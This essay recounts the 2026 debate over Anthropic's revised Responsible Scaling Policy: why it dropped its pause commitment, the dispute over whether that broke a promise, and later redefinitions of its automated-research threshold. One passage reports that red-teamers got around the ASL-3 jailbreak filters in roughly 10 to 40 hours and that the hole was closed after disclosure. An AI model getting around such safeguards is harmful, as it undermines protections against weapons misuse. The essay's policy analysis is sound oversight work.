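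When another reader asked what the company was doing about this, one of its defenders listed its support for regulation, funding of political groups, trials of outside audits and opposition to a ban on state AI laws. The reader agreed that opposing the ban was right but said none of these measures would ever force a developer to stop.

aysja found the grey zone itself more alarming than Karnofsky did. If nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree about it, then no company can know whether it is acting safely, and aysja thought it perverse to respond by abolishing the red lines. Karnofsky agreed that the political situation had become worse since 2023, though he thought the technical picture was somewhat better. He refused to accept that a stricter commitment was necessarily less reckless, and said that the new policy put Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide.

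That reply is mostly about how effective a pause would be as a warning to others, and less about the old policy's more basic purpose of keeping Anthropic from creating a danger it could not control. A pause would serve that purpose even if nobody outside the company found it convincing.

Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without clear thresholds that could halt development, danger might rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Karnofsky would say that no single clear threshold ever existed. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic has removed an unreliable alarm without a better one to replace it.

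### Pressure on the risk assessment

Karnofsky objected to the pressure the old policy put on people inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, it would have had to pause or slow down, which would have badly damaged the company and, he thought, done the public little good. He had therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not believe this pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove it before it did.

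Williams and Freund accepted that the incentive was a problem and pointed out that the escape clause would have created another. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was adding only a little to the risk posed by others, whether or not this was true.

aysja replied that Anthropic had removed the consequence and left the pressure. A company that makes money from its models will always prefer to find them safe, and the conflict will grow as the models become more valuable. If Anthropic could not assess itself honestly while a pause was at stake, aysja argued, that called its fitness to govern itself into question, and the company was now free to release very unsafe models.

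Karnofsky answered this objection by saying he had been describing psychological pressure, not pressure from executives. He compared it to the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake. People feel that reluctance everywhere, and it doesn't prove that an organisation's governance has failed.

The comparison doesn't quite fit his original account, in which the pressure came from a specific and very large cost to the company. Under version 3.0, a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause, so staff should find it easier to report one. But the commercial motive remains, because such a finding could still alarm customers and regulators. It could also require the board and the trust to approve the report and, in some cases, an outsider to review it. Version 3.0 probably makes honest assessment easier, though by less than Karnofsky suggested. It does so by making the assessment matter less to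 what the company does next. Anyone who wanted honest assessments mainly to stop a dangerous model will consider this a bad trade.

### Goals within reach

The rest of the case concerned motivation. A forcing function is a public goal that makes a company do work it would otherwise put off, and Karnofsky had hoped since 2023 that these policies would provide one. He thought the best goals were ambitious but achievable, and judged the old ones by that standard:

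- **Resisting jailbreaks under ASL-3** was ambitious, and Anthropic managed it. Researchers gave priority to the necessary filters largely because of the policy. Other teams then had to build the filters into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions and make sure that partners ran the same checks.
- **ASL-3 security** had two interpretations, one too easy and one too hard.
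- **ASL-4 preparation** was so daunting that it lost its urgency. The choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the deadline would not arrive soon.

He compared the change to running a 5K, where he would get a better time by trying to beat his personal record than by trying for a world record. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to contain goals of the first kind. Before setting each goal, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether they thought it was feasible and whether the company might later wish it had spent the effort on something else.

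Mowshowitz thought a list of aspirations was worth having but doubted that the fear of looking bad would motivate the company as strongly as the fear of having to stop. Karnofsky accepted that staff might have less to fear from missing a goal and called the question open. But in his experience, the old policy had motivated people mostly because everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly backed a goal. He thought embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews would still give people a strong incentive.

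In 2024 Nick Joseph attributed the policy's force to the threat of a blocked sale. The jailbreak work had both an achievable goal and a penalty for missing it, so its success can't show which mattered more. Version 3.0 keeps the achievable goals but drops the penalty. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic compromise by promising a minimum level of staffing or investment for the Roadmap's goals, which it could easily have done.

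Habryka questioned whether the jailbreak work had succeeded. He believed that an attacker could get around any model's protections in about ten hours, a trivial delay for someone building a biological weapon. Other commenters pointed out that his main example involved sarin, a chemical weapon, and that the ASL-3 filters had covered only biological weapons at the time. Someone involved in that attack confirmed this and said that a later method had worked on biological questions too. That method took about 40 hours, and the hole was closed after they reported it. Habryka conceded that he might be wrong. The exchange suggests that the filters were a real obstacle but could be overcome, which is roughly what "ambitious but achievable" should mean. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

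### Standards without a promise to follow them

In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends measures for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to take alone. One commenter thought this would make releasing a model without proof of safety seem like standard practice. Another replied that the recommendations were meant to prevent this, because Anthropic would now have to say openly when its own conduct fell short of them.

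The response was that opponents of regulation would call this hypocrisy, and that "it's hard to preach veganism successfully as a non-vegan". Nobody appears to have answered, but Karnofsky had considered a similar worry in his post. He admitted that regulators might dismiss the recommendations as empty talk, or might equally conclude that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation. He thought both messages were mostly true and did not want to keep the old policy to hide them.

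That is a good defence of candour, but not of the recommendations themselves. Elsewhere in the post, Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. By that reasoning, the recommendations that Anthropic doesn't follow are the least likely to become law. Mowshowitz saw the same tension and thought it was a reason not to give up commitments.

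Another objection concerned existing law. Karnofsky had written that no regulation came close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. A commenter cited Measure 4.2 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which a company will go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the "systemic risks" are acceptable. The commenter said every major developer had said it would comply. Laws in California and New York also require developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The commenter was not convinced that Anthropic had made a mistake, but asked how these rules differed from the kind that would have let it keep its commitments.

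Karnofsky does not appear to have answered this either. He could have pointed out, as the commenter acknowledged, that companies use the methods in their own frameworks to decide whether a risk is acceptable. A company with a lenient framework can therefore satisfy the rule without pausing, and would gain an advantage over a stricter one. Even so, the Code weakens the idea that Anthropic would be acting entirely alone, because its competitors have accepted the principle that some risks should stop a release. In its announcement, Anthropic listed the Code among the transparency rules that its policy had helped to inspire, but did not mention this requirement. In version 3.0, it said it would use separate documents to address legal duties that went beyond the policy.

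### Why then, and why no defined cases

Some readers accepted most of this but still wondered why Anthropic had not waited, since the safeguards might have worked out and the promise did no visible harm until a model crossed the line. Karnofsky answered that the promise was distorting the company's plans and risk assessments every day. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025 and wished it had gone faster. He also argued that a change at the last possible moment would look much worse, and that this moment might come soon.

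Asked why Anthropic had not kept the old policy and used the escape clause when it needed to, he said that this would not obviously have been wrong, but that staff would have had two incompatible plans, only one of which had goals they could reach. He also expected that nobody would react when the company invoked the clause, and that other developers would learn they could drop a safety commitment without consequences as soon as it became inconvenient.

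He gave a similar answer to the charge that Anthropic was starting a race to the bottom by abandoning the old ambition first. He argued that the promise to pause distorts the work at companies that care about safety, while companies that don't care will drop it as soon as it becomes burdensome and discredit safety policies in general. He did not believe that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of such a policy, so he saw little harm in admitting it.

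This argument is persuasive for promises that were always empty, but less so for a company that might have kept its word under public pressure. Williams and Freund worried that others would copy the weaker commitments and not the new reports. Karnofsky hoped instead that if Anthropic's first reports were good, outsiders would compare them with those of its competitors, who would feel pressure to match them. He admitted that nothing in the policy's text forces anyone to write a good report.

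He also denied that Anthropic had decided to go ahead whatever the risk. He could imagine circumstances in which it would be right for Anthropic to pause alone, and he had described them in a private document that he might turn into a public piece. He would not commit to pausing in those circumstances, because he had "very low confidence" that he could define them precisely enough. They depended on the political environment, what evidence the company had and who would find it convincing. Habryka urged him to publish the document.

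The difficulty is real, but it doesn't justify secrecy. If Anthropic had published a list of examples, labelled as non-binding, outsiders could have asked why it had not paused when one of them occurred. The company had just adopted this approach for its Roadmap. Anthropic can also describe some cases in advance, since it promises in Version 3.0 to delay if it has a clear lead.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model, though no such promise was in place. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of the model's training from November to January. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Nolan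 reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. In the accompanying essay, Amodei wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

The six-week delay supports Karnofsky's claim that dropping the commitment did not rule out slowing down. It also shows that investors will tolerate a short delay, at least from a leading company. But he had argued against a pause that might last for years while competitors caught up, and six weeks is too short to test that argument.

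## February and March 2026: the dispute over broken promises and the critics' verdicts

Many people who accepted Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause still thought the company had broken its word. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it. But he thought the company should never have published it and wanted people to hold Anthropic accountable for the promise. He argued the point with Karnofsky, Evan Hubinger and others in the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

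### What Anthropic's staff had told people

Karnofsky opened his post by conceding that it had "been easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and would pause alone if it had to. He added that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Habryka replied that this was more than an impression. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He had been asking them about a separate promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he believed Anthropic had made and then broken. In almost every conversation, he said, they contrasted any vague promises on that subject with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment he should hold Anthropic to.

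These were mostly private conversations, and Habryka is a long-standing critic of the company. But others gave similar accounts. Ruben Bloom, who has worked with Habryka on LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had first cited the promise about the frontier as a reason to worry less. After the company abandoned that promise, he said, "the story for Anthropic's safety was the RSP".

Better evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, he wrote that much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thought made sense. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement and merits criticism", and he counted himself among those who had acted poorly. This is the fullest known admission on the subject by anyone at Anthropic, though he was speaking for himself.

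Thomas and Habryka did not blame Karnofsky, because he had not worked at Anthropic when it made the promise. Another commenter was less sure, because Karnofsky had once said in a report supporting if-then commitments that companies would delay their models if necessary. Karnofsky pointed out that the same report suggested an escape clause for companies whose less careful competitors were about to overtake them. Habryka said this was why he had no complaint about Karnofsky. He said other employees had told him at most that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, and none had said that the company would keep its commitments only if everyone else made similar ones.

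### The argument over one comment

Habryka's main written example was a comment Hubinger made in October 2023. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear "under what conditions it would actually pause", for how long, or what safeguards would let Anthropic continue. Hubinger replied that the critic had evidently not read the policy. He called the conditions "very clear", quoted Anthropic's commitment to pause, and said he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". His colleague Zac Hatfield-Dodds marked the comment with an "agree" reaction.

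When Habryka quoted this in 2026, Hubinger said it had nothing to do with the present dispute. The critic had claimed that the text was unclear, and Hubinger said he had shown that it was clear, without addressing whether Anthropic might later change it.

Habryka responded with an analogy in which a LessWrong user worries that the site will pass private messages to third parties. Habryka tells the user that the privacy policy plainly rules this out, and scolds them for not reading it. A week later he uses a clause that lets him change the policy, and sends the messages to strangers. When the user protests, he says he was only describing what the policy said at the time.

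He also pointed to the word "actually" in the original complaint, which he took to be about what Anthropic would do and not only what it had written. He then drafted the reply he thought Hubinger should have given if Anthropic had always seen the policy this way. In this draft, which appears in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger would have told the critic that the RSP "does not commit Anthropic to anything" and that the company kept the full right to change it.

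Hubinger's defence is literally correct on one point. The critic did say that the policy was unclear, and the policy did state when Anthropic would pause. His 2023 comment answered the rest of the complaint less completely. Anthropic had set no length for a pause, which would last until the safeguards were ready, and Hubinger agreed elsewhere in the discussion that Anthropic had not yet written the conditions unrelated to security.

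But Habryka is more convincing about how a reader would have understood the comment. Someone who doubts that a company will ever pause, and is told that it "commits to pausing", will reasonably conclude that the company intends to do it. The privacy analogy is unfair for a different reason. In the story, the site changes its rules so that it can immediately do what they prohibited. Anthropic announced its policy change, which came more than two years after Hubinger's comment and before the old rule had forced it to stop anything.

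According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. The market's terms made no exception for a change in the policy, and its estimate had fallen to about 0% by April 2026. If Hubinger did think a pause was that likely, he was probably sincere in 2023 and not merely trying to silence a critic. But that belief also suggests that he too thought the commitments would constrain the company in practice.

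Readers disagreed about the exchange. One commenter, who had needed a moment to see Habryka's reading, agreed with him that people should not use "commit" to mean "commit unless we change our mind". Habryka also convinced Mowshowitz. Thomas thought employees probably had used the policy to dismiss critics, but that the disputed comment was a bad example.

Hubinger's one concession about the policy itself was that people should now expect less from such policies. He said their success had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become very unlikely. Version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

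### Whether the promise was binding

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, withhold new ones, or both, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet their safety procedures. It rejected the excuse that other companies' models were dangerous too, and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

The board could amend all of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the commitment bound Anthropic's managers but not the board. Anthropic said it expected most amendments to be incremental, such as adding a safety level, and the text gave readers no reason to expect one that removed the pause itself.

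Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had "always" warned that it might revise away key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This describes version 2.0 fairly well, but it overstates the warning in version 1.0, which was about an extreme emergency. A competitor can decline to make a commitment without creating one.

Karnofsky also quoted a model clause proposed in 2023 by METR, with which he had worked on the idea. It would let a developer continue if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was "no longer safe". The clause is good evidence that Karnofsky never wanted responsible companies to stop while others went ahead. It is weak evidence about what Anthropic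 had promised, because Anthropic's emergency clause in version 1.0 was much narrower.

METR's clause was also written on the assumption that a company would issue a warning when it abandoned its limits. Karnofsky said he would now tone down the language about unacceptable and immediate risk, because he no longer expected the evidence to be so clear.

He rejected the idea that loosening a commitment is wrong in itself. He had always seen the first policy as a draft, and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". If he had known how they would react to later changes, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start. He thought people should judge each revision on its merits, without presuming it was bad or harmless. He also thought it was unhealthy to make companies afraid to admit mistakes.

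The LessWrong writer aysja objected that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure that had been the main reason to support the policy. Karnofsky answered that his other major projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and that people should expect the same of a completely new kind of risk management. Another commenter replied that going back on safety commitments is not the same as a project turning out differently from its founders' vision.

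Karnofsky is right about most of the policy's contents. Anthropic shouldn't keep using a bad test just because it once promised to. But people value a promise to pause mainly as protection against the company's later judgement being wrong. The promise can't provide that protection if the company may drop it whenever it concludes that doing so would be better.

On the texts alone, Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure when it withdrew a promise. But a company can do that and still let down people whom its staff had encouraged to rely on the promise.

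The timing counts against Anthropic. Thomas said that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change that February. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment". The company had not yet decided to change it, and Mowshowitz reported confirmation that the board approved the new version only "very recently". Even so, Anthropic could have told readers that it was reconsidering the commitment, which would have given outsiders about a year to adjust.

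### Who relied on it

aysja said that many people had relied on the promise and had even made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed that there was "at least some truth" in such claims, but was surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans as a result. Apart from Hubinger's disputed comment, he had seen almost nothing, and he could not recall encountering such promises himself. He had, however, been at Anthropic for only about a year, so he had missed the period in question.

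Habryka did offer some specifics, though he named no one. When people told him that the United States had to beat China to powerful AI, he would answer that China would steal the models. They replied that it couldn't, because Anthropic had committed to being secure against such theft. He believed that some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that this level of security was out of reach. This is a plausible case of harm, but it comes more from the security commitment than from the promise to pause.

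More broadly, Habryka argued that the strategy of persuading AI companies to accept if-then commitments had failed: "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." In his account, people worried about AI had faced a choice around 2023 between asking governments to slow development directly and seeking these commitments from companies. Most chose the commitments, and many went to work at organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities. He estimated that about 60% of talent and funding had shifted to plans of this kind.

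Others disputed the figures. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said that only two or three of its staff had previously worked full time on technical AI safety. After a commenter named 14 METR employees with long ties to the field, Barnes admitted overstating the claim but maintained that few of them had held such jobs. Karnofsky said that interest in testing had begun before if-then commitments, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither. Habryka then conceded that he had overstated the proportions, and estimated that the policy had shaped perhaps 15% to 20% of Anthropic's safety work.

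They also disagreed about what would have worked better, and neither persuaded the other. Karnofsky saw even less political support for an immediate pause than for conditional rules, and thought testing models and adding safeguards had changed how companies behaved. Habryka answered that he had meant measures such as legal liability for harm and limits on building data centres, not an immediate pause. He thought those measures had made more progress.

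Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, put the charge of reliance to Thomas in its most precise form. He asked when Anthropic had decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment, since the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when the environment is unfavourable. Thomas said there had been no such moment, because none of the versions had spelled out what a commitment was. The early ones had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". Ó hÉigeartaigh also listed four ways in which he thought Anthropic had benefited from the stronger impression:

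| Alleged benefit | Thomas's answer |
|---|---|
| Dismissing and undermining critics | Expected that this had happened |
| Recruiting people worried about safety | The policy "definitely played some role", but talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more |
| Arguing for voluntary commitments when governments were considering stricter rules | The aim had been to get if-then commitments written into regulation |
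| Attracting investors who cared about safety | Declined to discuss fundraising, but noted that an early funding round came well before the policy |

Thomas accepted much of the first two charges but disputed the third. On regulation, he explained what supporters of the policy intended, but that doesn't rule out that their efforts made stricter rules less likely. He asked Ó hÉigeartaigh to explain how they had done so.

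This exchange partly answers Karnofsky's complaint. An employee has now said that the policy helped Anthropic to recruit, and that staff made it sound firmer than it was. Still, no one has said publicly that they took a job, invested money or gave up a campaign because of the promise. Anyone who did may have good reasons for keeping quiet, especially if they still work at Anthropic.

### The defenders' financial interest

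One commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* found it "truly astonishing" that readers had written about the change at such length without mentioning money. The commenter wrote that Dario Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic went public, and so did Karnofsky through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Habryka made a similar point about the employees who had called the policy a commitment. He argued that it had given them social permission to work at an AI company, and that they were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

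Another commenter suggested that the money might also give staff an altruistic motive. Many had promised to give away much of their wealth, and by a rough estimate their donations could increase yearly spending on AI safety about tenfold. Someone who believed this might accept a softer safety policy to help the company's share sale succeed. The commenter was unsure whether to endorse this reasoning and said they would worry about their own bias if they were an employee. They were right to worry, because a person who expects to do good with the money has another reason to overlook the harm done in earning it.

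Karnofsky does not appear to have answered the objection. In his post, though, he said that the outsiders who would review Anthropic's Risk Reports should own no shares in the company and have no connections that could even look like a conflict of interest, a standard that neither he nor his colleagues could meet.

His interest does not refute his arguments, most of which readers can test for themselves. But it is a good reason to want an outsider's opinion where he asked readers to trust his judgement, for example when he said that the pressure to find models safe had not led to any unreasonable decisions.

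### GovAI and METR

Williams and Freund gave the most detailed outside verdict, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the new policy.

They gave several reasons for changing their minds. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Its Risk Reports would cover some models used only inside the company, which can be dangerous before the public sees them. The reports would also explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. No other frontier developer did this in a structured way. The Frontier Safety Roadmap also set out concrete steps, while the old policy had referred to ASL-4 standards without properly defining them.

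They had also always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would carry out the pause, which the escape clause had made conditional from the start. As they saw it, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow in practice.

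This preference is reasonable, but Anthropic had more than three options. It could, for instance, have dropped the general promise and kept a narrower one for the worst cases. Williams and Freund wanted more unconditional commitments, such as requiring board approval to release models above a certain level of ability. They also noted that Anthropic no longer said whether it would pause if it failed to meet even the modest commitments it still made on its own. In April Anthropic added that it may choose to pause, without promising to do so.

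On the broken promise, they largely agreed with the critics about Anthropic's past conduct but supported its decision. They said Anthropic had given the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it, so people might reasonably trust its new commitments less, and that it could rebuild trust only by following through. They also worried that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. In their view, the change's overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

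METR had more at stake than most critics, since it had helped develop the idea behind these policies. Chris Painter, who works there, said Anthropic believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He took this as further evidence that society was unprepared, and he worried about losing clear thresholds. But he liked the new emphasis on public risk reports and safety goals that outsiders could check.

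Barnes did not judge the new policy in the thread. Habryka claimed that METR's purpose had depended on if-then commitments, and Barnes replied that METR existed to keep the world from being taken by surprise and would keep trying to determine how dangerous current models were. Barnes allowed that METR might have emphasised such commitments more in the past. SaferAI, which had accused Anthropic of moving backwards in 2024, does not appear to have published a separate verdict on version 3.0.

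### Supporters, with and without regret

Some people outside Anthropic welcomed the change. The AI safety researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary commitments to slow down had been "a nice idea in 2024", when they might have led to an international agreement. In davidad's view, that was no longer plausible, and racing now gave most people alive the best chance of a good outcome. A LessWrong reader who had criticised details of version 3.0 preferred its general approach, arguing that unilateral promises based on the absolute level of risk had never made sense strategically or morally.

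Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with davidad about voluntary commitments but sounded less cheerful. He said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like, "which is sad", and was now trying to find out which firm commitments would achieve the most. Habryka objected that a company can't learn this by making firm commitments and then replacing them, because a commitment it is only trying out is not firm.

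Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of version 1.0, although he considered the new policy a substantial improvement. Karnofsky recognised this reaction in others but said he did not share it. He was disappointed that governments had shown so little interest in strong regulation, but "affirmatively excited" about the new policy.

Thomas also expected too few people to discuss whether version 3.0 was any good. He had three significant complaints and predicted he would see none of them on social media. Mowshowitz sympathised but thought critics were right to concentrate on the broken promise, because new statements are harder to criticise productively if the company may not be bound by them either.

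Mowshowitz himself concluded that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. But he gave Anthropic credit for saying so before it had to, which he considered better than quietly changing the rules just before a release. He objected that a good reason for breaking a promise does not undo the harm of breaking it. He did not think Anthropic should have kept the promise only because it had made it, and he said that almost nobody thought so.

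He wrote that from then on Anthropic had "no commitments, only statements of intent", and he asked its staff to stop using the word. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka told him that the right word was "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz rejected that too. A LessWrong commenter suggested saying that something is "Anthropic's policy". This seems the most accurate wording, because publicly adopting a policy goes further than stating an intention, but everyone knows that policies can change.

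Mowshowitz promised to admit error publicly if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself.

### Those who trusted Anthropic less, and those who had never trusted it

Other critics saw the change as confirming a pattern. Garrison Lovely, who had accused Anthropic of backpedalling in 2025, called this the "inevitable ultimate backtracking" and said that self-regulation had always been a farce. Lovely still gave the company credit for standing up to the US government in a dispute with the defence department. Rob Bensinger, who had been slower to take this view, was coming to think that he would have predicted AI companies' behaviour better by assuming that their staff were prone to justify breaking promises for the greater good.

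A reader of Mowshowitz's post no longer took Anthropic's statements at face value, but was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its promises than they punished OpenAI for caring less about safety. The worry is fair, because companies will learn to promise less if ambitious promises bring them more anger than modest ones. Karnofsky's wish that he had proposed a less ambitious policy suggests that he had already drawn that lesson.

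One participant in the LessWrong thread told Habryka, who had been sceptical of these policies, that his perspective on them had "aged better than mine". The participant planned to write about why, but still disagreed with much of what Habryka now concluded. A participant in a 2023 LessWrong dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, had already pointed out the weakness, describing Anthropic's policy as "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions", though they thought that this was probably acceptable.

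Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, claimed similar credit. He said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been "right to call it empty". A commenter under the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post looked for where he had called it empty and could not find it. Yudkowsky had called measures of this kind insufficient, which is not the same as calling them empty. Another commenter recalled a conversation at a 2024 conference where he had made such predictions in front of more than 30 people, including Anthropic staff. The first commenter agreed that this should count for the people who were there, and would have accepted the word of several witnesses. But the commenter thought Mikhail Samin, who had published an article in November 2025 calling Anthropic untrustworthy, had a clearer right to say "I told you so".

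Commenters in the same discussion debated whether anyone could have written a better policy. One mocked Anthropic for writing ambiguous thresholds, ignoring complaints about them, and then being surprised when its models turned out to be ambiguous cases. Another doubted that anyone had both complained at the time and suggested criteria that looked good in hindsight, and asked for evidence. The first replied that it was not a critic's job to work out how a company could safely build dangerous technology.

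In March 2024, at least one group, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had both called the thresholds too vague to verify and proposed numerical limits on risk. Those limits would have made clear how much danger was too much, but Anthropic would still have needed a way to measure the danger, which was also the difficulty with its own thresholds.

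## April to July 2026: amendments after readers' comments

Anthropic amended version 3.0 four times in less than five months. It credited readers with two of the changes, both in version 3.1, and said that a third, in version 3.4, came out of "discussion". It did not say that anyone outside the company had asked for the other changes.

In February Karnofsky had rejected the idea that Anthropic could revise its policy at any time. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite had taken about a year, and that he wanted future changes to meet some friction, but less than that. The first amendment came 37 days later. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would normally pay more attention to the exact text of such a policy, but that in this one "the fundamental design principle is flexibility". The wording still mattered in at least one place, because Anthropic twice redefined a threshold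 on which several of its promises depend.

### What counts as doubled progress

The automated-research threshold is meant to mark the point where AI speeds up its own development so much that all the other dangers arrive quickly. Anthropic's promises to delay a model and the rule that an outsider must review some Risk Reports apply only past this threshold. If Anthropic raises the threshold, both take effect later.

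In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI as a whole was improving twice as fast or that AI tools had made researchers twice as productive. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company said it meant the first.

The two readings differ more than they may seem to. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

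Researchers who were twice as productive would probably fall well short of that. They would have no more chips than before, so the gain from computing power would stay at threefold. Even if their extra productivity doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, the total gain would be 27-fold (3 × 9), which is a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold with the same chips, they would need a 27-fold gain from algorithms, or three normal years' worth in one.

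Anthropic therefore chose the much more demanding reading. "Clarification" is a fair description of this change, because the company had very likely intended that reading all along. It had calculated the similar threshold in version 2.0 by squaring a yearly gain.

But Anthropic made other changes to the threshold in version 3.1 that readers had not, on its account, asked for:

- **A second way to cross.** A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This can only make the threshold easier to reach.
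- **A different baseline.** Anthropic now compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and no longer with the years 2018 to 2024. This could make the threshold higher or lower.
- **A test of the cause.** It must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.

The new baseline makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check. They can try to estimate how fast AI improved between 2018 and 2024, but nobody can observe how fast it would be improving today without AI tools. Anthropic said on its web page that neither of the updates readers had prompted significantly changed the policy's substance. In the changelog, it more accurately acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

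### When the rest of progress slows down

Oddly, the baseline in version 3.1 meant that a model could meet the main condition for crossing the threshold while AI improved no faster than before. Suppose AI has been improving ninefold a year, and a chip shortage would cut that to threefold without AI tools. If AI tools treble the gain, AI still improves ninefold a year. This counts as double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect, because a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in succession (3 × 3 = 9).

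Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) closes this gap. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. In the example, that earlier pace was ninefold, so the total would have to reach 81-fold (9 × 9), and the model does not cross the threshold.

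Anthropic argued that if other factors kept slowing progress as much as AI sped it up, there could be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", but admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Extending the example shows that Anthropic had a good reason to change the rule. Suppose the chip shortage ends, other progress returns to ninefold, and AI tools still triple it, for a total of 27-fold. Under version 3.1, doubling a ninefold rate would require 81-fold progress, so the model would drop back below the threshold even though AI progress had sped up.

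Even so, the change raised the threshold. Progress now had to be double the higher of two rates instead of double only one of them, so it could never qualify sooner than before. Anthropic also changed some wording without mentioning it in the changelog. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but by version 3.4 the trend had to seem likely to do so.

The higher threshold also has a drawback. In the example, AI tools contribute as much to progress as everything else combined. A company that relied on AI tools this heavily would be at risk if the tools had dangerous goals, however fast the field was moving. Anthropic would still have to discuss that danger in its Risk Reports, but its promises to delay would not apply unless the model could also replace all of Anthropic's researchers.

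METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised a related objection to the February Risk Report, that AI might substantially speed up research before it could fully automate it. Anthropic had partly anticipated this. Since version 3.0, it has written in the policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements "may be sensible", but it had not added any by version 3.4.

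In August Anthropic reported that progress had not yet doubled but, according to SiliconANGLE, it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In November, four months after raising the threshold, Anthropic told investors that it had met the new one.

### Freedom to pause

Readers also asked whether Anthropic could still pause work when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic said that it had already been free to do so under version 3.0. In version 3.1 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations that its promises do not cover.

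This goes slightly further than a clarification, because it reveals something about the company's intentions. But outsiders could hardly show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause strongly enough. The sentence also doesn't answer Williams and Freund's question from March about whether Anthropic would pause if it missed its own remaining commitments.

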